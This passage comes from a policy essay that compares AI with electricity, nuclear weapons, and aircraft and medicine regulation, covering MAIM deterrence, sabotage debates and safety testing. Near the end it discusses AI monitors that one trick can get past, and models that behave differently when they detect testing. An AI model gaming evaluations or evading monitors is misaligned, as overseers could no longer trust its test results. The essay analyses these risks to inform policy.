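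If AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, that is a reason to expect gradual change in the labour market, but it gives no protection against misuse. An attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether society has prepared.

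Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent for that argument is computer security. Programs that search automatically for flaws in software have long outperformed unaided people, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites on the early internet. Defenders caught up only after the damage was done, which is tolerable when a website is down for a few days but would not be in an epidemic. Kapoor and Narayanan hope that biological attacks can be stopped at the steps after planning, such as obtaining materials and equipment, where governments can already intervene.

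### Electricity and military power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the advantage in rivalry between states goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology across the most sectors, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. An older theory holds that a country rises by dominating a few leading industries before its rivals do. On Ding's theory, a country that builds the best AI models could lose ground to one whose ordinary firms make better use of slightly worse models.

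In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply similar reasoning to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to improve many military activities directly and to help indirectly by making industry more productive, with both effects taking decades. In the late nineteenth century, people expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons, including rays of destruction. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board ship.

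Armed forces also depended on civilian industry. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. American coastal forts used direct current until the cost of keeping a separate system led the army to accept the alternating current that civilian utilities had chosen.

Russia's military suffered because the country lacked such an industry. Its forces had advanced electric mines, and they jammed Japanese radio as early as 1904, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and few trained people. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Germans obtained detailed Russian marching orders from poorly protected messages and captured 100,000 men.

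Russia was poorer than Britain, so its lack of an electrical industry might not be the real explanation. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarine warfare. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in total, and Russia's Bars-class submarines sank eight in 1916 and 1917. This makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, although the comparison covers only two countries and two technologies.

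Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They would also expect AI to strengthen the countries that already lead, as long as those countries' armed forces can draw on many competent AI engineers. They warn that AI differs from electricity, notably in the autonomy of some AI systems.

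The theory is about military effectiveness as a whole, so it does not rule out that a single application could matter early. Ding and Dafoe observe that nuclear fission had few military uses but great strategic consequences. An AI system that could disable an enemy's power grid would matter a great deal in a crisis, even if the army using it still did its logistics without AI.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

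In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan reduced the policy advice in *AI as Normal Technology* to improving resilience and promoting diffusion. To build resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and small businesses use AI to find their own security flaws, and to pay outside experts who report flaws in more than tech companies' products. They also want suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders better, and trusted experts to look for gaps in the safeguards by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Most of these measures would be useful even if the attacker had no AI.

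Narayanan and Kapoor's other main goal is to reduce uncertainty. They distrust policies based on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because past events provide no usable frequencies for calculating it. They would rather see funding go to research on poorly understood questions, such as how criminals and hostile states actually use AI.

They are wary of what they call extraordinary interventions, which are policies that restrict activity before anyone has shown harm, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal process of government. They think a policy with more of these features needs a stronger justification. They consider export controls on AI chips modest, and they think evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they oppose making non-proliferation the main defence.

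Kapoor and Narayanan oppose non-proliferation for AI partly because they think it would not work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation relies on controlling enriched uranium, because weapons are hard to build without it. They see no equivalent for AI, since the basic techniques are well known and, by their estimate, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. Governments would have to keep extending their control, first to open-weight models, then to ordinary paid access and perhaps to the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the system, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner similarly concludes that the approach would not work beyond a couple of years, though she is open to some of the same restrictions as part of a wider strategy.

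Their other reason is that treating AI as exceptional can do harm. Someone who fears a superintelligence will want a small, trustworthy group to control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI to commit terrorism, undermine democracy or enrich themselves at others' expense, and concentrating control would make some of those dangers worse. Restrictions also deprive the public of useful tools and may outlast the fears that produced them. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

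There is also a security argument for resilience. RAND counts managing AI risk as one of five races between countries, because AI's value to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents and misuse.

The policy's weak point is implementation. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. Restricting a few companies is easier, since the president can do much of it alone. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. But if it doesn't, the country will have neither resilience nor restrictions, which strengthens the case for restrictions that would gain even a few months.

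### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation called STABL (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, limits how fast society changes. They also still describe resilience as the most neglected defence and alignment as only one defence among many.

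Narayanan and Kapoor's attitude to recursive self-improvement has changed more. Their 2025 essay barely mentioned it because, as they explained in the guide published that September, they thought AI could not overcome external limits, such as regulation, by improving its own design. They acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement was achieved. They now take the prospect seriously enough to put measuring it first on their research agenda, although in their early tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

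In 2026 they also write that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change", whereas in 2025 they emphasised that keeping control of it did not require drastic intervention. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was mainly about restricting AI and the later one is about reforming the organisations that use or regulate it. For instance, clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing can safely become faster, and criticise people who treat existing procedures as fixed. They have therefore moved some way from the idea that AI can safely be left to spread at its natural pace.

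### Whether the category is too wide

An obvious objection is that if "normal technology" includes both electricity and a machine that can do most cognitive work, calling AI normal doesn't help us predict anything about it.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable model and its effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They accept that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and describe it as a very weak claim, but they think it is worth stating because it conflicts with the belief that superintelligence would overcome any obstacles along that chain.

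This reply gives the thesis some content but makes it hard to test. If effects lag behind capabilities however fast the capabilities grow, no new model can count against it. The guide says that even a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of the view. The predictions about elections and persuasion are easier to check, as is a test attributed to Narayanan. According to a commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. Frontier agents that complete long software tasks with little supervision at least partly meet that description.

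Even if the essay is right that AI will transform society slowly, the transformation could still be larger than any before it. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

Hesse's test, that the things compared must share the cause of the outcome, makes the objection more precise. Electric motors took decades to pay off because people had to redesign factories around them, and the motors could not help with the design. AI can help to redesign the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the remaining limits are outside the technology, in laws, experiments on people and agreements between organisations, and that some of these limits should remain. This is convincing for medicine and the courts,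 but much less so for work that people already do entirely on computers, such as programming, much of AI research and breaking into networks, which may not need a similar redesign.

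## The view that AI is like nuclear weapons

If AI can speed up programming, AI research and hacking without anyone having to rebuild a factory, one country might gain a decisive military lead long before AI changes its economy. Some people therefore compare AI with nuclear weapons instead. The best-known statement of their case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta.

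Hendrycks and colleagues think comparing AI to electricity or the printing press is misleading because it leaves out the dangers that make AI a matter of national security. One state might use superintelligence to overturn the balance of power. People who want to cause a catastrophe might obtain AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists. Humans might also lose control of the systems. No government has gone to war to stop a rival from adopting electricity, but several have bombed or sabotaged other countries' nuclear programmes.

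The strategy has three parts. Deterrence would discourage rival states from racing to superintelligence. Non-proliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by controlling AI chips, guarding model weights against theft and putting safeguards on models. Competitiveness would strengthen the country's economy and armed forces through AI, partly by making more chips at home. People who compare AI with electricity could accept most of the competitiveness policy. Deterrence is the most original and most disputed part of the strategy.

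### How AI deterrence would work

Nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union came to depend on three conditions. Each side could roughly count the other's missiles and bombers. Each could keep enough weapons safe, mainly in submarines, to destroy the other's cities even after a surprise attack. And each knew roughly what would provoke the other to retaliate in this way, above all a nuclear attack on the other's territory.

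These conditions took years to develop, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. From 1945 to 1962, she writes, the two sides were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

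Hendrycks and his co-authors call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear version. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the reasoning in answer to critics. It has roughly six steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that overpower its rivals, perhaps including a defence against their nuclear missiles.
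2. No rival would trust a promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.
3. The likeliest route to it is "intelligence recursion", a form of recursive self-improvement in which AI systems do all the research without people. A small lead could then become overwhelming, or everyone could lose control.
4. Frontier AI projects are easy to damage. They need data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, their security is lax, and their chips come through fragile supply chains.
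5. A threatened state can therefore sabotage a rival's project, starting with covert tampering and cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres.
6. Each state, expecting this, gives up trying for dominance, and in time the rivals agree on inspections that replace some of the spying and sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat of sabotage already exists, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. They want states to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on how severe each response is, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

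| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | To destroy an attacker's cities afterwards | To sabotage a project before it succeeds |
| What rivals must be able to see | Missiles, submarines and bombers | Progress inside data centres and research teams |
| What must survive an attack | Enough weapons to strike back | Nothing, because the threat is not retaliation |
| What crosses the line | Above all, a nuclear attack | AI systems designing their successors without people |
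| What counts as success | No nuclear war | A delay of some years, until states can verify an agreement |

Some critics object that MAIM lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could retaliate as reliably or tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, since a saboteur acts before the danger arrives and the fear of sabotage can deter states even if nobody knows who would do it. They add that they used the nuclear parallel mainly to explain the idea.

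This is a fair reply, but it means that the long record of nuclear deterrence is not evidence for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, a closer but less reassuring precedent. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq enlarged its nuclear programme and hid it. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided not to. None of these target countries could have struck back with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both could today.

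### Whether a rival could see the project

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is an unreliable way to measure AI progress, because new algorithms can matter as much. Satellites can photograph data centres, but they can't show whether a developer has found a more efficient way to train models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. Senior US policymakers said it had surprised them.

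A state could make such mistakes by seeing a threat where there is none or by missing a real one. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, but China is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a new kind of model and do nothing while China pulls ahead. Since each side knows that the other may attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first. More spying would not entirely solve this problem. Spies who watch a rival's project can also steal its methods, and a state that fears sabotage will try to make its project look less advanced than it is.

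Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict likelier, but say the same is true of any race to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would spy on AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, and MAIM would at least add warnings, talks and eventually inspections. This answers critics who assume that the situation would be calm without MAIM, but it doesn't fully answer the worry that MAIM would make sabotage more respectable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become more accepting of sabotage, and leaders who regard it as legitimate self-defence may need less evidence to order it.

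### Whether sabotage would stop it

A major power could probably damage one data centre easily, but the AI project could survive because the company can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere and its researchers remember what worked. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that the American AI industry is so large that crippling it with bombs or missiles would take a major attack, which US nuclear and conventional forces already do much to deter. A small act of sabotage would be easier to deny but might achieve less.

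*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a non-profit group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, identifies a further assumption. There must be a stage at which rivals can detect dangerous progress and still interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all writing for RAND, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it abandons it or carries on and is sabotaged, so if the two outcomes are about equally bad, it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful because it would slow the project, force the state to spend money on protection, and encourage it to choose methods less dangerous than full recursion. If the state persisted, others would know that it was hostile and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify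 these steps, but the options left after sabotage has failed look much like war.

MAIM also conflicts with the non-proliferation part of the strategy. Companies need much better security to keep model weights from terrorists, but under MAIM they should not protect their projects so thoroughly that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. A laboratory could meet both aims only if its defences stopped terrorists but still let in a foreign intelligence service. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both protection and deliberate vulnerability, and that most American AI projects belong to private companies, which would have to agree to stay vulnerable.

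### What would cross the line

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were building the next generation without human involvement. They distinguish this from present-day research, in which AI assists people. But companies can hand over the work gradually, so it may be hard, even for people inside the company, to tell when human contributions stopped making a difference.

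David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years, and that states could choose an earlier threshold if necessary. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. They point out that American generals have hinted they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and that nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. This example is weaker than it seems, because both sides can see a blackout, whereas recursion would happen inside a company's computers. States may also have left the grid alone for other reasons.

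A treaty could define the line that states must not cross. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed an international halt to frontier AI development that signatories would enforce, if necessary, by bombing a rogue data centre. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, similarly would allow threats of force, in extreme cases, against a state that had broken well-defined safety standards. But he warns against a strike that a frightened state might launch when no such standards exist.

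Hendrycks and Khoja think states would reach such an agreement through deterrence, because wary rivals will not accept limits that nobody can enforce. They may be right, but most of the objections to MAIM apply to the period before an agreement, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

### Whether a lead would last

Both the fear of losing a race to superintelligence and the case for sabotaging a rival assume that the winner could dominate everyone else. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes this in Kreps and colleagues' collection, at least where the other side has nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons mean that no great power can safely invade it. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker. He compares conflict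 between nuclear powers to an auction, which the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome and will accept a greater risk of nuclear war.

To escape this, a state would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would probably fail at both. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The enemy could build decoys, choose its routes by coin toss, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If sensors could see through the oceans, the enemy could keep its missile submarines in a large lake. If it faced a perfect missile shield, it might smuggle bombs into the other country, as criminals smuggle drugs.

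Fearon also doubts that brilliant designs would quickly become usable weapons, because people would still have to build factories, train troops and settle many disagreements about how to do both. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about diffusion.

Some of these defences seem sturdier than others. Fearon wrote in September 2025 that he would be surprised if nuclear communications could not be made impenetrable. Since then, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. Breaking ordinary software falls far short of disabling a nuclear arsenal, but the discovery suggests that human experts can overlook weaknesses in systems they trust. Submarines and smuggled bombs depend much less on software.

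Fearon's argument also doesn't apply equally to every country. He accepts that advanced AI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they would have to rely on allies. He takes no position on AI systems that threaten people on their own, which is the other half of Hendrycks and Khoja's case for stopping recursion.

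The United States is the only state to have had sole possession of such a powerful weapon, from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in August 1949. In that time it did not attack the Soviet Union, and it could not stop the Soviets from dominating eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, stresses the restraint of President Truman's administration. The small number of American bombs also mattered, and Soviet spies helped shorten the monopoly. A lead in AI could likewise be short and hard to use.

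Unlike an atomic bomb, which could not help anyone design a hydrogen bomb, a better AI model may help its owner build the next one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that this could turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". Whether this happens depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and whether rivals can copy the results.

So far rivals have usually caught up. According to Ferguson, Anthropic estimated that others, including developers of open-source models, would match Mythos within six to 18 months. He adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may already have done so. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection, expect the gaps between major powers to stay too short for one of them to remake the international order. But people still directed most of the research when the past gaps occurred, so those gaps are weaker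 evidence about the case that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors, in which AI does all of the research.

Permanent dominance over other nuclear powers therefore looks unlikely, though nobody can rule it out. Mueller also points out that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack American data centres even if Fearon was right. But they may be content to follow closely, steal what they can and put AI to better use.

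### Racing, slowing down or making a deal

Mueller sorts the ways to discourage such an attack into protecting the target, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. These can undermine one another, since sharing technology may calm a rival but also strengthen it. One of his less demanding recommendations is that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI would do for its armed forces. He concedes that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate because doing so attracts investors.

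Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when no state knows how far the others have got. She proposes shortening this period by moving quickly and letting rivals see some indicators of progress, such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Once it arrives, AGI might help governments predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a threat, which could prevent some crises caused by misunderstanding. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not, but her proposal depends on this openness as well as on speed.

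Brundage sees speed itself as the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each said that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. By 2025 outside testing of new models took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. He fears that armed forces will automate for similar competitive reasons, and that two automated systems could then respond to each other so quickly that fighting would spread before anyone understood why. The precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading sent share prices plunging.

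Since then, companies have sometimes held back models despite competition. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. But the companies made these decisions voluntarily and could reverse them.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that an ordinary arms-control treaty would work, because military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be recognisably different, for example by running on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Such a requirement could help an inspector tell an attack drone from a delivery drone, but it would do little to expose a race to superintelligence, which could take place entirely in a civilian data centre.

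### A Manhattan Project or a détente

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a similar programme to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes a leading role for the army, which built the original project's secret towns and guarded its laboratories.

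Hendrycks and his co-authors compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that China would probably notice such a large effort, see it as a bid for dominance and try to sabotage it. The original Manhattan Project worked partly because America's enemies did not know enough about it to interfere.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development, whereas the US government started the Manhattan Project and controlled what came out of it, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* emphasises. Officials can obscure this difference when they call public spending on AI a "Manhattan Project". CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* criticises the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses AI for scientific research, on these grounds. The government owned the original bomb, which was a weapon for a war that Congress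 had declared, whereas Genesis relies on private partners, on commercial terms that officials had yet to settle.

Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which a race tends to reduce. She recalls that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Germany never came close to building one. Allied investigators had largely established this by the end of 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued. A race can evidently continue after the reason for it has gone, and the same could happen with AI projects that people justify by what China might be doing.

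Ferguson uses nuclear history to argue that the United States and China should pursue détente, a deliberate easing of tension, rather than a crash programme. The détente would be based on an arms-control agreement for AI. The two countries would use their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, and American companies would have to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Otherwise, he fears, China may decide it must act before an American cyberattack, most obviously by taking control of shipping around Taiwan and of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

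The weakest part of this argument is the claim that China would want such a deal because it is behind. Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He thinks China differs because it is exposed to a pre-emptive American attack, but the Soviet Union was also exposed to one when it rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. Timing is another difficulty, because if other developers match Mythos as soon as Anthropic expects, states would have to reach an agreement almost immediately or design it for more advanced models.

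Ferguson supports his warning by observing that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors. Comparing these counts exaggerates the preference for weapons, since a reactor is an entire industrial plant and a warhead fits inside a missile. His observation that the bomb came years before the first nuclear power station is more relevant, although AI has developed in the opposite order, with a huge civilian market from early on.

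The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts comparisons like these because they usually suggest a reassuring outcome. People who invoke the nuclear arms race know that the superpowers managed it. That is no reason to expect that AI will be managed too, but it doesn't count against détente. Détente has to be judged on whether China and the United States would keep to it.

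### Who decides to release a model

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares this power to that of the heads of AI companies, who can decide to release a model that other people may then use to harm millions. The danger in both cases is that so much depends on one person's judgement. Her article for War on the Rocks cites a former colleague of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in June 2026 calling for the government to stop the release of risky models.

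AI company executives face weaker restraints than a president who controls nuclear weapons. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch, while executives answer mainly to investors. Gibbons concludes that oversight has to be compulsory and apply to every developer. The order Trump signed in June asks some companies to submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary.

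A company's board can dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors.

Releasing an AI model also differs from launching nuclear missiles in ways that affect how much oversight it needs. A launch order takes effect within minutes, and nobody can recall the missiles. A company that runs a model on its own computers can release it in stages, watch how people use it and withdraw access, although it cannot undo harm already done. If the company publishes the weights, it permanently gives up that control, so the case for requiring someone else's consent is strongest for that kind of release.

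## The view that AI is like aircraft and medicines

Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a safety agency has certified the design, and drug companies cannot market a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. People who want similar rules for AI think the methods that made flying safe can also limit AI's dangers.

The most prominent of them is Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would have to follow such rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI "at least at the current stage" with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and takes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model for regulation. Under his proposal, developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated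 research that could make the other three dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of a danger in one of these areas. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei favoured laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because he feared that rules written before the risks were clear would miss the important ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policies. He warns that 95 per cent of the effort of complying can go into requirements that turn out to matter very little. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

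### What Anthropic would let a regulator do

A more detailed framework from Anthropic (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would get access to the full report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review of the report. Anthropic admits that there is no mature profession of such evaluators yet, and that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

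The framework is less like aviation regulation than the essay implies. An airliner can't enter service until it is certified, so the manufacturer has to wait if the regulator is slow. Under Anthropic's main option, a company could release a model unless the agency found a violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency. It might have to go to court for any remedy, or it might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but they leave the burden of stopping a release on the government.

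The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar weakness in another framework, which requires the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate a model before release but does not let it block the release. The developer may go ahead if the evaluators miss a deadline, so the rule is weak if the agency has too few staff.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds exempt start-ups, which partly answers this charge. But the framework's remedies include an order to restrict access to a model that people already use. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it could obey such an order, whereas a large rival that publishes its weights could not. The rules might therefore suit Anthropic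 better than some of its competitors. That is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the details, though it doesn't show that testing is a bad idea.

### How aviation shows that an aircraft is safe

Regulators define airliner safety partly with a number. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. This figure applies separately to each kind of failure, such as losing all the flight controls, though people sometimes apply it to the whole aircraft.

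EASA's guidance explains where the number came from. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one accident caused by system failures per ten million hours. They assumed, as a round figure, that an airliner has 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each to occur no more than once per billion hours.

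No manufacturer could prove through test flights alone that an aircraft's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. If a failure happens on average λ times an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. So if testers see no failures in T hours, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show a rate below one in a billion, they would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. All the world's airliners together fly tens of millions of hours a year, so even they would need decades.

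Engineers instead work out the rate from things they can measure. They know from tests and years of service how often a particular pump or sensor fails, and they install more than one of anything essential. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

This calculation is badly wrong if the systems are not independent. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems at once. More than 100 people died in the crash landing. Investigators study such accidents, and regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

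Software has no parts that wear out, so aviation authorities regulate how engineers write it rather than asking for its failure rate. For the most critical programs, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test that code exhaustively.

### How much of this AI has

Nobody has failure rates for the components of a large AI model, because its weights are not parts with separate functions. A developer cannot trace a requirement such as "do not help anyone make a biological weapon" to particular weights. Researchers have tools for studying a model's internals, but Ortega (2025) noted in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that these could not yet reliably explain why a model had produced a given output.

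Developers can build some redundancy into AI systems by adding filters, a second model that monitors the first, and a person who approves risky actions. If two monitors each miss one attack in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if companies train both on similar data, the same trick may get past both, and the second monitor then adds almost no protection. Two copies of one model are likely to fail together, as the DC-10's hydraulic systems did.

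The accident record for AI is short. Airliners of one design fly for decades, but AI developers replace their best models within months, and a good safety record for one model is only weak evidence about the next.

One advantage AI has over aircraft is that developers can run huge numbers of tests at once. If a short test cost one cent, three billion would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford. But the rule of three works only if the tests resemble real use and the testers can recognise every failure. Long agent tasks also cost far more than a cent, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

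Fewer tests provide much less reassurance. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous results could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if people used the model 100 million times a day, it would produce 30,000 dangerous results daily.

Medicines may be the closer comparison, because regulators approve some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work. Regulators rely on trials in people and keep monitoring the drugs after approval. The rule of three applies here too, so if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, that side effect probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Rarer or slower harms may appear only once many people take the drug. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

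Discovering harm only after release is tolerable, if sometimes tragic, when a drug harms only the people who take it and doctors can stop prescribing it. It would be terrible if the harm were an epidemic that a model had helped someone start. Drug approval is also slow. Amodei says a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, and a frontier model would be long obsolete by then. He wants drug approval to become faster, partly by letting AI simulations replace some experiments.

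### Learning from near misses

An accident record is probably the easiest for governments to supply of the things aviation has and AI lacks. Ortega, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a legal duty to report AI incidents, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life-science research.

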